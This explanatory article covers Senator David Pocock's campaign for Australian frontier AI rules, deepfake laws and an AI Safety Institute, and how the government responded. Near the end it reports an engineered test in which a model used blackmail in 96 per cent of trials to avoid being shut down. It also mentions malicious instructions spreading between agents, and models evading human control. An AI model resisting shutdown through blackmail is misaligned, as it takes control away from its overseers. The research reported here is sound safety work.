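# Senator David Pocock's push for an Australian AI Safety Institute and frontier AI rules

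## Who is David Pocock, and what did he do on the Senate's 2024 AI inquiry?

David Pocock is an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the small territory that includes Canberra. He has pressed the Australian government to create an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. He also wants binding rules on advanced AI and laws against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio of people saying or doing things they did not. He had already set out much of this in four pages attached to a Senate committee's report in November 2024.

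Pocock captained the Wallabies, Australia's national rugby union team, before entering politics. In May 2022 he won one of the Australian Capital Territory's two Senate seats from the Liberal minister Zed Seselja and became the first independent to represent the territory in the Senate. Voters re-elected him in May 2025.

Pocock sits on the crossbench, meaning he belongs to neither the government nor the official opposition. His influence depends partly on how many seats the other parties hold. A bill needs 39 votes in a full Senate of 76. After the 2022 election, Labor, the governing party, held 26 seats and the Greens held 12. When the opposition Coalition of Liberals and Nationals voted against a bill, Labor and the Greens together were one vote short, and ministers had to bargain with Pocock or one of a handful of others. The 2025 election gave Labor and the Greens 39 seats between them,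 so his vote now matters mainly when those two parties disagree.

His other powers do not depend on how many seats each party holds. He can sit on committees, and his website lists seventeen. He can question ministers and officials at Senate estimates, the regular hearings on spending and administration. Committee members can attach additional comments to a committee's report, or a dissenting report if they disagree with it. He can also introduce bills, though these rarely become law without government support because they must also pass the House of Representatives. None of this binds a minister, and committee recommendations and senators' comments on them are only advice.

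### The government's proposal of September 2024

The inquiry ran alongside the government's own work on AI. In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough to prevent harm. In September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), proposed ten "mandatory guardrails", legally binding duties for organisations that develop high-risk AI or use it to provide a product or service. Those organisations would have to:

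1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear internal responsibilities and a plan for complying with the law;
2. find and reduce risks through a standing risk management process;
3. secure their systems and control the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that a human can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell users when AI makes a decision, interacts with them or generates content;
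7. give affected people a way to challenge an outcome;
8. share information about data and models with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment and certify that they comply.

One clause of the record-keeping duty, aimed at the largest developers, would require anyone training a state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities to disclose the training run to the government. Systems would undergo a conformity assessment before going on the market and again after any significant change. The department did not settle whether the developer, a third party or a public body would do the assessment.

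Much depended on which systems counted as high-risk. For systems with known or foreseeable uses, the department proposed a set of principles instead of a fixed list. An organisation would consider the risks to a person's human rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would then assess how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

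That test works poorly for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The department reasoned that once a harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, but asked the public whether a narrower test, such as a threshold of computing power, would be enough. The University of Sydney objected that a blanket rule could cover low-risk products, including its own chatbots, and asked whether the government meant to regulate every system that uses such a model or only the models themselves.

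The department also offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law. Under the "domain specific" option, agencies would write them into existing statutes. Businesses already know those statutes, but the department expected silos and gaps, since some regulators have no power to impose duties before a product reaches the market. Under the "framework" option, parliament would pass one law with common definitions and duties. It would take effect only where other laws were amended to refer to it, and existing regulators would enforce it. The "whole of economy" option was a new AI Act, with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator. It would cover developers and close the gaps, but might duplicate existing rules. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces privacy law, was worried about duplication and preferred the framework option to a new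 AI regulator.

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, kept all three options open when he launched the paper. He said in *Press conference on AI guardrails policy* that the government would consult for four weeks and then choose. He declined to pre-empt the consultation when reporters asked whether companies would face fines and whether he hoped to have the guardrails in place the following year. The consultation closed on 4 October, and by mid-October the government had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility*, a briefing by Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) for the law firm MinterEllison.

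### What the committee heard and recommended

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. *Introduction and background* (2024), the opening chapter of the committee's final report, says it was asked to examine the opportunities and impacts of AI in Australia, including bias and error, regulation overseas, the local industry, threats to democracy and the environmental cost. The terms of reference did not mention catastrophic risk. Labor's Tony Sheldon chaired the committee, and the Greens senator David Shoebridge was his deputy. The front pages of the printed report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), list the other members as Pocock, the Coalition senators James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, and a second Labor senator (Fatima Payman until 4 July, then Lisa Darmanin).

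The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between May and September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. It was due to report on 19 September, but the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so the committee could see what part AI played in the American election. In the meantime, it published an interim report on elections and deepfakes.

The committee spent much of its time on general-purpose models and their makers, and its exchanges with Google, Meta and Amazon went badly. *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the final report's chapter on risks and rules, describes these exchanges. Senators sent Google a list of 28 of its products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google answered that it trains only on publicly available data. Amazon would not say whether it trains on material from Kindle, Audible or Prime Video. Meta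 confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer when senators asked about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp.

The committee wrote less about catastrophic harm, covering it in four of the chapter's 178 numbered paragraphs. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. The committee instead defined frontier models by their danger, as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security. Its examples were systems that could design chemical weapons, exploit flaws in safety-critical software, produce persuasive disinformation at scale or evade human control.

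The committee's main source here was a submission from Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation. Good Ancestors pointed out that Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. In Good Ancestors' view, signing committed Australia to develop policies and ways of evaluating such models, support international safety research and work more closely with other countries. By Good Ancestors' own summary, the submission also covered biological risks and called for safety screening of synthetic DNA. The declaration is evidence only of what governments were prepared to sign, and the committee's passage cites no tests of dangerous capabilities. The committee still accepted that preventing catastrophic uses is a key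 consideration in regulating AI.

The committee made thirteen recommendations (*List of recommendations*, 2024). The first and most important is for new economy-wide legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI, modelled on the department's third option. The committee also saw merit in the framework option and conceded that a standalone Act might duplicate existing rules. It preferred the Act because it feared that amending one law at a time would leave gaps in rights and protections, and that fast-moving technology would force parliament to amend those laws repeatedly.

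The second and third recommendations dealt with how to define high-risk AI. The committee wanted principles together with an open list of examples, and it wanted the list to include general-purpose models. The department had already proposed covering those models, so the committee was largely endorsing the government's draft, but it gave its own reasons. It complained of secrecy, market power, the "theft" of copyrighted work, the scraping of personal data and the companies' avoidance of its questions, and it noted the wide range of uses for the models. It did not cite chemical weapons or loss of control. The committee answered the objection that compliance would be burdensome by saying that companies that can afford to build such models can also afford to comply.

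The other ten recommendations covered support for Australian AI capability, AI at work, payment and transparency for creative workers, automated decisions by government and business, and the growth of AI infrastructure. In his comments to the press, Sheldon emphasised the tech companies' conduct. "These tech giants aren't pioneers, they're pirates," he said, as quoted by Dudley-Nicholson of the Australian Associated Press in *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright 'pirates'*.

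None of the thirteen recommendations was for an AI safety institute, although several witnesses and submitters had asked for one or a similar oversight body.

### Pocock's comments, and those of the other parties

In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) backed all the chair's recommendations but thought some needed to "go further, faster". He asked the government to introduce legislation for the mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period and to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. He also asked it to prioritise its electoral communications bill, with amendments banning AI in electoral material before the next election, and to strengthen the Copyright Act while funding a copyright register and better enforcement.

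He complained mostly about how long the government was taking. It had responded to its first consultation in January, issued a voluntary standard in September and closed its second consultation in October, but parliament was entering its last sitting week of the year, and possibly of the term, with no guardrails bill before it. His deadline was still demanding, because ministers had not yet chosen among the three legislative options and the department had warned that finding or creating a regulator for a new Act would take time and money.

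Pocock was harsher about the companies. He singled out Google, Meta and Amazon as witnesses who "lacked transparency", and wrote of the "continued disdain" with which multinational technology companies treat governments that try to regulate them. He concluded from their conduct that rules leaving social media companies to assess and regulate content have obvious pitfalls, and that disclosure of what goes into algorithms and language models is urgent. The evidence supports the second conclusion well, since a company that will not tell a parliament what it trains on is unlikely to tell anyone else without a legal duty. It has less bearing on whether the models are dangerous. Pocock wrote little about that in his own words in 2024. The phrase "frontier safety risks" appears in his comments only in a quotation from Greg Sadler, the head of Good Ancestors, who had argued for a safety institute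 on the British model.

The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, shared Pocock's irritation with the companies and with the government, whose inaction they called "a disgrace", but they disagreed with him on the remedy. In their *Dissenting report*, they said they would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close. They argued that an AI Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" when Australian productivity was barely growing, and would put at risk the 200,000 new jobs and up to $115 billion a year that forecasters expected from AI. They relied on submissions from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the technology industry group DIGI, all of which had pointed to laws that already cover many uses of AI.

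The dissent is persuasive on some points. McGrath and Reynolds opposed the committee's fifth recommendation, which would class AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, because they saw no reason to class every use of AI at work that way. The department's own payroll example suggests that they had a case, at least against a broad reading of the recommendation. Their productivity claim is weaker. They didn't estimate what an Act would cost, and their $115 billion matches the top of a range that the department took from a report by two interested parties, Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. That figure is also an estimate of what AI might add to the economy, and only part of it, if any, would be lost to regulation of high-risk uses. Husic had cited the same $115 billion in support of the guardrails, arguing that businesses and the public will use AI more once they trust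 it. Neither side offered much evidence on which effect would be larger.

Shoebridge wrote for the Australian Greens that the committee's focus on high-risk AI left many mainstream uses without proper consideration, though none of them is free of risk. He found it "a little disappointing" that the committee had not proposed an overarching strategy. He called for consultation on a national AI strategy and for guidance to stop companies from using old contracts to acquire performers' voices and likenesses. He also wanted to limit automated decisions without human intervention to cases where they leave the people concerned better off, and he wanted a plan for the energy and water that data centres consume. Of the senators who commented separately on the final report, only Pocock asked for a safety institute, which neither Shoebridge nor the Coalition recommended.

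The reply of the Australian Government (2026) to the inquiry reached parliament on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the committee had reported.

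## What has he proposed against deepfakes, in elections and outside them?

Pocock first wanted to keep AI-generated material out of federal election campaigns. Since November 2025 he has also sought a general legal right for Australians over the use of their faces and voices. Parliament has passed neither measure.

### The gap in electoral law

Tom Rogers, then Australia's Electoral Commissioner, gave evidence at the first hearing of the Senate's AI committee on 20 May 2024. In the Australian Electoral Commission's *Opening Statement* (2024), he told senators that the commission had neither the legal tools nor the technical capability to deter, detect or deal with false AI content about the voting process. Such content had already appeared in the United States, where an automated phone call that January, reportedly using a clone of President Biden's voice, had urged New Hampshire voters to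 skip the primary election.

*AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes two relevant sections of the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918. Section 321D requires electoral material to carry an authorisation, which tells voters who is responsible for it. Section 329 makes it an offence, during an election period, to communicate material likely to mislead voters about the casting of a vote. The commission interprets this as covering where, when and how to vote, but not the reasons for choosing one candidate over another.

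In the last week of a campaign, a party could run a convincing deepfake video, with a cloned voice, of the rival leader promising to cut the age pension. If the video carried the required authorisation, it would comply with section 321D. It would not break section 329 either, because the lie concerns a policy rather than the ballot paper. If the party left out the authorisation, the commission could act only on that omission. It could also act if the fake leader told supporters to number their ballots in a way that would waste their votes. Otherwise the real leader's main remedy would be to sue for defamation, which requires proof of serious harm to reputation and is unlikely to produce a result before polling day.

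Rogers did not dispute any of this. "If it's authorised, it's currently lawful," he told the hearing, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *AEC powerless to stop deepfake calls*, and he left any change to parliament. He wanted a clear warning on all AI-generated election material but did not ask for a blanket ban, according to AAP's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads*. The commission also did not want to police political deepfakes, iTnews' *AEC checks Meta AI's handling of election questions* reported.

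### The Albanese and Dutton videos

Pocock made deepfakes himself to demonstrate the problem. He posted two to social media on 7 September 2024, and Evans (2024) reported on them the same day in *Senator David Pocock creates AI deepfakes of Anthony Albanese and Peter Dutton*. He released the videos nearly eight months before the 2025 election, though some later accounts place them in that campaign.

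In one deepfake video, Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, stands in a courtyard at Parliament House and announces a total ban on gambling advertising, phased in over three years. In the other, Peter Dutton, then leader of the opposition, promises full support from what appears to be the Coalition's party room. The government had not adopted this policy. It had repeatedly delayed its gambling legislation after Labor backbenchers revolted against plans to water down a recommended total ban.

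Pocock told viewers "That video is fake" in the Instagram posts, according to AAP's *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning*. He called the clips "pretty low-budget" and fairly easy to make, and predicted much better ones in an election campaign. He wanted Parliament to ban AI in election material during the five sitting weeks left that year.

Writing in the local press, Johnson (2024) noted in *Pocock makes deepfakes of PM and Dutton* that the speech did not quite flow and that some phrases came from the leaders' earlier appearances, but thought the videos would easily convince many voters. In a comment piece, *It shouldn't be too hard to outlaw political AI deepfakes* (2024), Johnson wrote that Pocock had shown how easily fraudulent AI could win or lose an election. That claim is too strong, because Pocock showed only that a senator could make passable fakes on a small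 budget. He did not test whether people believed the videos or would change their votes because of them.

Neither Albanese nor Dutton appears to have replied in public. The office of Don Farrell, the special minister of state responsible for electoral law, answered for the government. "This is not technology we can stop," his office said, though it accepted that Australians needed some protection from deliberately false content. It was considering the Electoral Commission's advice, but the electoral reforms then being prepared dealt mainly with donations and campaign spending.

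Andrew Hughes, an academic at the Australian National University, told Evans that a ban would be hard to enforce because the authorities would be responding to content that voters had already seen. A ban would probably still deter registered parties, which can be traced and have reputations to protect, but anonymous or foreign accounts have much less to fear. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a party leader discussing how he had compromised the election caused controversy two days before the vote, which would leave any regulator very little time to act.

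### The interim report and the electoral bills

In its October 2024 interim report, the committee recommended voluntary codes on watermarking AI-generated content before the coming election. It also wanted a thorough review of stronger measures, including a ban on political deepfakes during election periods, but parliament would not have to legislate until the election after that. It also recommended applying the mandatory guardrails to electoral uses of AI, aligning any new restrictions with other planned laws, and improving public understanding of AI.

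Pocock wanted to reverse the order, with a ban first and the detailed work afterwards. Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI, he argued, and could hold one more while parliament considered the rules. In his comments on the interim report Pocock made four recommendations:

1. a legislated ban on any generative AI content in election material, in particular deepfake videos and voice clones, before the 2025 election;
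2. mandatory codes for AI in elections, with a review of the ban and new disclosure rules in time for the following election;
3. truth in political advertising laws, starting from a 2023 bill by the independent MP Zali Steggall;
4. a duty on political parties to disclose what personal data they collect, how they will use it and whether it could train AI models.

He said the ban was consistent with South Korea's approach in the 90 days before an election, but his wording was broader. The Australian Electoral Commission described the Korean law as prohibiting campaign videos that use deepfakes. Pocock's proposal covered "any generative AI content", which on its face would include a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph, or a leaflet that a candidate drafted with a chatbot. South Korea's experience is also mixed evidence for a ban. Its election commission reportedly found 388 pieces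 of AI-generated content that breached the new law before the April 2024 election, so officials could detect violations, but many still occurred.

The Greens agreed with Pocock about the urgency and proposed a temporary, targeted ban. The Coalition disagreed. In their *Dissenting report* on the interim findings, McGrath and Reynolds said they would welcome a review but would not support a rushed law that restricted speech, and feared "that the cure will be worse than the disease". They objected most strongly to truth in political advertising laws, arguing that telling truth from opinion and falsehood is "inherently subjective" and should be left to the public, not a government body, however independent.

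That argument has some force against Pocock's third recommendation, since somebody would have to rule on contested claims about tax or hospitals. It is weaker against a ban on deepfakes, because an official can check, without taking a view on gambling, whether Albanese stood in a courtyard and promised to end gambling advertising. But Pocock's ban also covered AI material that deceives nobody, so the two senators could fairly object that it restricted more speech than the problem required.

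The government's electoral communications bill, to which Pocock had wanted to add an AI ban, lapsed without passing before the May 2025 election. Australians therefore voted with no federal ban on political deepfakes and no legal duty to label them. The pension advertisement described above would still have been lawful under the Electoral Act, as it was when Rogers gave evidence.

Pocock tried again on 30 July 2025 with a bill of his own, the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (2025). According to the summary on the Parliament of Australia's website, the bill would prohibit people from authorising certain electoral material that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent, including deepfakes. It would also require disclosure when material has been created or modified with digital technology, set up an Electoral Communications Panel, and end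 the ban on broadcasting election advertisements in the last three days of voting.

This is a better design than the one he proposed in 2024. A party could still use AI for an honest illustration if it labelled the result. Authorising a deceptive deepfake, which now makes it lawful, would become unlawful. In November 2025 the bill was still before the Senate, which had not acted on it since the day he introduced it.

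The law had not changed by October 2026, when Jeff Pope, Rogers's successor, appeared before another parliamentary committee. The Queenslander's *'Biting heads off puppies'* (2026) reports that the independent MP Kate Chaney asked him about deepfakes of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash or biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the commission could not contain either. He suggested a legal requirement to label deepfakes, but warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication, a limit on legislation that the High Court derives from the constitution. He also worried that the more the commission had to judge content, the more people would challenge its impartiality.

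Political parties have meanwhile started using deepfakes. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports truth in advertising laws, listed examples in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). At the 2024 election in Pocock's territory, the Canberra Liberals ran a fully AI-generated advertisement with a deepfake of the Labor chief minister. In Victoria in 2026, the Liberals based a deepfake campaign on rumours that the premier naps at work, and Labor put the opposition leader into a Halloween-themed advertisement. Browne calls this use "widespread and reckless". The examples bear out Pocock's prediction that deepfakes would enter campaigns. But the Victorian ones sound closer to mockery than to the convincing fake announcements he warned about, so a labelling rule would suit them better than a ban.

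### The "My Face, My Rights" bill

On 24 November 2025 Pocock introduced the Online Safety and Other Legislation Amendment (My Face, My Rights) Bill, which would protect all Australians, not only politicians. Australian law already deals with sexual deepfakes. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can order platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, and since 2024 sharing a sexually explicit deepfake without consent has carried up to six years in prison. Someone whose cloned voice is used in a scam has far fewer options. In a statement issued the day he introduced the bill, *New bill to protect identity in deepfake future* (2025), Pocock accused the government of being "asleep at the wheel".

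The bill defines deepfake material as a realistic image, recording or video of an Australian's face or voice that is false because someone used technology to create or significantly alter it. Making a deepfake would remain lawful, but the bill would penalise a person who posts one online knowing that its subject does not consent. Consent must be express, voluntary and informed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025* (2025). The bill includes exceptions for law enforcement, legal proceedings, and medical or scientific purposes. ABC News also reported exceptions for journalism and satire. Dundas Lawyers' *Bill to allow victims of AI deepfakes to sue for emotional damages* explains the provisions in detail.

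A victim would first complain to the platform, which would have 48 hours to take the material down. If it did not, and the victim had also complained to the eSafety Commissioner, the commissioner could issue a removal notice to the platform, the internet provider or the person who posted the material. The recipient would normally have 24 hours to comply. Posting a deepfake without consent or ignoring a notice could bring a civil penalty of up to $165,000 for an individual and up to $825,000 for a company.

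The bill would also let victims sue directly, under a new civil wrong in the Privacy Act. It would apply when an adult uses or discloses a deepfake, knows that it is one or is reckless about it, and either causes the subject some detriment or profits from it. Detriment includes distress, embarrassment and "being misrepresented in relation to a matter", so a plaintiff would not need to show the serious harm that defamation law requires. A court could award damages for emotional distress, order an apology or a correction, or make the defendant hand over any profits. Implied consent would defeat a claim, as would any of the usual defences to defamation, including honest opinion and publication in the public interest.

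Unless Albanese and Dutton had agreed to them, Pocock's own videos would seem to meet the bill's definition of non-consensual deepfake material, because they were realistic and false and misrepresented both men on a matter of policy. Pocock would have had to rely on an exception or a defence. His admission that the videos were fake would not have been a defence in itself, though a court could have taken it into account when setting damages. He might well have won on public interest grounds, but the example suggests that a lot of political speech would depend on the exceptions.

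The bill also has weaknesses. Platforms would have two days to decide whether a clip is fake and whether its subject agreed to it, and some would probably remove genuine but embarrassing footage to be safe. The two deadlines add up to three days, which is too long for a fake that appears on the eve of an election, unless a court grants an injunction sooner. Dundas Lawyers reads the bill as banning only Australian residents from posting deepfakes, and as letting the commissioner issue a removal notice only after someone breaches that ban. If that is right, the removal scheme would do little about scams run from overseas, even though Pocock cited a consumer regulator's warning about AI scams when he introduced the bill.

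Industry minister Tim Ayres responded that the government would wait for the outcome of a review, according to *Victims of AI deepfakes could sue for emotional damages under new bill* (2025), a digest of press coverage on MP Kate Chaney's website. Pocock had said he might ask the Senate to send the bill to a committee in 2026. Digital Policy Alert still listed the bill as under deliberation in June 2026, with no step recorded after its introduction. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

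The government has concentrated on sexual deepfakes. Its online safety bill of September 2026 would let the eSafety Commissioner issue removal notices to "nudification" services, which are websites and apps that use AI to undress people in photographs (McConvey, 2026, *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability*). That power would not help someone whose face or voice appears in a fake investment advertisement or a fake political speech.

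## What did he want from an Australian AI Safety Institute, and what did the country get?

Australia joined the Seoul Declaration, which came out of the second international AI summit, in May 2024, and campaigners have treated it as a promise ever since. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* quotes a commitment by the participants to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the commitment more loosely, as strengthening international cooperation on governing AI. By August 2024 the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all moved to set up institutes, but Husic had not said what Australia would do.

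### The case put to senators in August 2024

On 16 August 2024 the Senate's AI committee heard from two people who wanted an Australian AI safety institute. Greg Sadler is from Good Ancestors and also speaks for Australians for AI Safety. Soroush Pour is chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a startup that tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of human control.

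Australia already had a National AI Centre, whose job is to get businesses to adopt AI. Sadler praised the centre but told senators, in a passage Pocock later quoted, that it had a "competing requirement with safety". Its officials would make their own work harder if they announced that a popular model was dangerous. Sadler therefore wanted a separate body like Britain's, specifically to study the risks of the next generation of models.

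Pour told the committee that those models could pose grave risks to public safety, and that the outcome could be catastrophic if the government did not work to prevent it. He added that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". His own company would belong to that industry, which is a reason to discount this claim more than his safety warning. The campaigners supported the export claim with a forecast that AI assurance, the business of checking that AI is safe, could be worth US$276 billion worldwide by 2030. Nobody knows how much of that Australian firms could win.

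Microsoft also supported an institute. Lee Hickin, then its AI technology and policy lead for Asia, told the committee there was "not just a need, but a value" in having Australia represented among the world's institutes. Hickin now runs the government's National AI Centre. A body that tests and advises but cannot regulate poses little threat to a large developer, so this part of Pocock's programme was likely to meet less resistance than the mandatory guardrails.

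Pocock complained at the hearing that Husic was creating temporary expert bodies and had taken no steps towards a lasting institute. When witnesses told him what Canada and Britain spent on theirs, he said, "That seems very doable to me." His complaint fits the AI Expert Group, which Husic had set up to advise on testing, transparency and guardrails (*New artificial intelligence expert group*), and whose term ended that September. But it overlooks the 2024–25 budget, which had earmarked A$21.6 million to reshape the National AI Centre and establish a permanent advisory body with members from industry, universities and civil society. That body would have given advice rather than tested models, and the government never appointed anyone to it.

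In November 2024, Pocock recommended a budget-funded "national AI safety centre" but did not specify its size, legal powers or independence from ministers. The only design in his comments is Sadler's. The following April, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) still described Australia as the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had not yet delivered on it.

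### The institute announced in November 2025

Husic lost the portfolio after the May 2025 election and Tim Ayres took it over. On 25 November 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, announced an institute that would open in early 2026. It would assess new AI systems, publish research, share information with regulators, advise where laws might need updating and join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

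The institute does not enforce the law, although the announcement said the government would make sure it "has capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". It is a unit of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and both ministers have since said that it is not a regulator. The journalist Cam Wilson wrote in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* that the body "has no real powers". The institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, so its access to models depends on the companies' goodwill or on partners who already have access.

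Researchers who had wanted an institute welcomed the news but worried about the details. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that the institute needed a leader focused on frontier AI "with credibility in Silicon Valley", because that person would have to negotiate with AI companies for access. His colleague Alexander Saeri wanted it to have enough money for computing power as well as salaries, and a mission statement centred on frontier risks. Alex Hawke, of the opposition Coalition, said the institute did not make up for "Labor's dithering".

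The government did not give a budget that day, but a figure of A$29.9 million over four years emerged in December. By then the department had also confirmed that it would not go ahead with the advisory body. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) pointed out that the institute, unlike that body, would give outside experts no permanent place. That is a loss for anyone who shares Sadler's worry about competing duties. The National AI Centre and the institute now have separate teams, but the same department and minister are responsible for both.

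### Pocock's questions at Senate estimates

The Senate's Economics Legislation Committee questions the industry department at estimates, and its records contain little on AI safety before the institute existed. The topics listed for the department in the committee's *Key issues* in June 2024 do not include it. Pocock attended on 7 November 2024, about three weeks before he published his recommendation. According to the official transcript, the committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2024), he asked Ayres, then an assistant minister, why the national science agency CSIRO had to cut its research when it had "a $100-million hole" in its budget. Ayres replied that a temporary funding measure had ended and that research priorities shift over time. In the science and technology session that followed, senators asked at length about a quantum computing deal but did not ask about AI safety. The committee's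 *Official Committee Hansard* (2025) does not list Pocock as attending on 27 February 2025, and the department's topics that day did not include AI safety.

The committee took up the institute on 4 December 2025, nine days after the government announced it. The committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the "structure and governance of the AI Safety Institute" among the day's topics. It was apparently at this hearing that Pocock warned of "huge, huge potential downsides to letting AI rip" and accused the government of "basically giving us industry lines". He urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Ayres denied that his approach was light-touch. He said existing laws already applied to harms from AI, and regulators were responsible for enforcing them in their own sectors. He promised details of the institute's structure early in the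 new year, which amounted to an admission that the government had announced the body before deciding how to run it. The department made a more telling disclosure in the same round of estimates, when it revealed the end of the advisory body in answer to written questions from the Liberal senator Jane Hume.

Pocock was also at the committee's hearing on 12 February 2026, where AI policy took up about five pages of the transcript. The committee's summary, *Key Issues*, does not attribute the questions to particular senators.

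His best-documented exchange, on 2 June 2026, began with an appointment the government had not announced. In May, ABC News (2026) had learned from two unnamed sources that Kate Conroy had started as the institute's first general manager. When asked, the department confirmed this, gave her title as general manager, AI governance, and said her team was setting up the institute.

Conroy has a doctorate in philosophy and has kept her role leading work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force. She earlier wrote rules for AI in the Queensland government and co-authored a framework that became the national standard for governments' use of AI. Her record in AI ethics and public administration is strong, but it is not quite the Silicon Valley credibility that Noetel had in mind. The government had not asked for that in its job advertisement, *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, which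 accepted qualifications ranging from computer science to law and public policy and offered the post at the lowest grade of the senior executive service.

At the hearing, Pocock asked why the government had not publicly announced the appointment and why the institute had so little money compared with its British and Canadian counterparts, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. Only A$3.5 million of the A$29.9 million was for the financial year then ending. He told Ayres that the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI, citing concerns about democracy, society and jobs.

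Ayres defended the institute. He said it was one element of a three-part National AI Plan and had received "substantial investment" to monitor and test AI and make recommendations about risks and trends. It was recruiting more staff. It would stay inside the department and advise, not regulate, and he had "no apprehensions" about the department's capacity to give him frank and fearless advice. The government was "carefully and deliberately" setting it up much like the British and Canadian institutes, which also sit within departments. He expected it to develop over time and meet whatever challenges Australia needed it to.

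Ayres was right that the foreign institutes sit inside departments, which matters because Pocock's side had cited the British one as the model. He was less convincing on money, because he called the sum substantial without addressing the comparison. He also does not appear to have explained the silence about Conroy, which seemed inconsistent with his promise in November that the institute would "operate with transparency".

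### How small is the budget?

Dudley-Nicholson gives Britain's institute A$120 million a year. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, puts Canada's at about A$50 million over five years and Singapore's at about A$11 million a year. Dividing these sums by years and by population gives a rough comparison:

| Country | Average per year | Per resident per year |
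|---|---|---|
| Britain | A$120 million | A$1.70 |
| Singapore | A$11 million | A$1.80 |
| Canada | A$10 million | 24 cents |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | 27 cents |

Pocock's comparison with Britain holds on any measure. His comparison with Canada is weaker, because Canada has about 50% more people than Australia and spends slightly less per person. The A$3.5 million also covers a year when the institute had barely begun, and funding averages A$8.8 million a year over the remaining three years.

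Total budget is a better yardstick than spending per head, because testing a frontier model takes much the same computing power and expertise in a small country as in a large one. An institute with a sixteenth of Britain's budget can therefore do far fewer tests. The independent MP Kate Chaney used the same sixteen-to-one ratio in April 2026 and linked Britain's money to its early access to major models, including Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from public release as too dangerous. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she asked for up to A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia close to the British level. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thought it would be hard to give "meaningful support and advice" on the sum available, and said the safety institute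 would have to choose its subjects carefully. Its remit, which runs from frontier models to scams and unfair automated decisions, makes that choice harder.

### What the institute was doing by July 2026

Charlton gave the fullest public account of the institute's work at a conference in Sydney in July. In *AI Safety Forum*, he said the institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations". That puts its opening around the middle of the year, not in early 2026 as planned. He did not name the models or partners, or say whether any models were tested before release, so it is hard to tell whether Australia has anything like Britain's access.

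He gave more detail about people and projects, saying that Professor Paul Salmon was about to start as research lead for safety science and that the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. Agreements signed in May gave Australia access to British and Canadian testing methods and expertise. The new institute was working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what goes wrong when many AI agents interact. For instance, a false or malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent even if no single company has made a mistake or can see the whole network. The new institute was also supporting a CSIRO project on how people can oversee and check very capable systems, with results due later in the year.

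Charlton's language had moved much closer to that of the 2024 witnesses. He called human control the "defining question" of AI safety and described a test in which a model used blackmail in 96 per cent of trials to avoid being shut down. He made clear that researchers had engineered the scenario and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He also compared AI to aircraft, which cannot fly without certification. The comparison is awkward for his own institute because an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, but his testers can only report their findings to regulators, who may not have the power to act.

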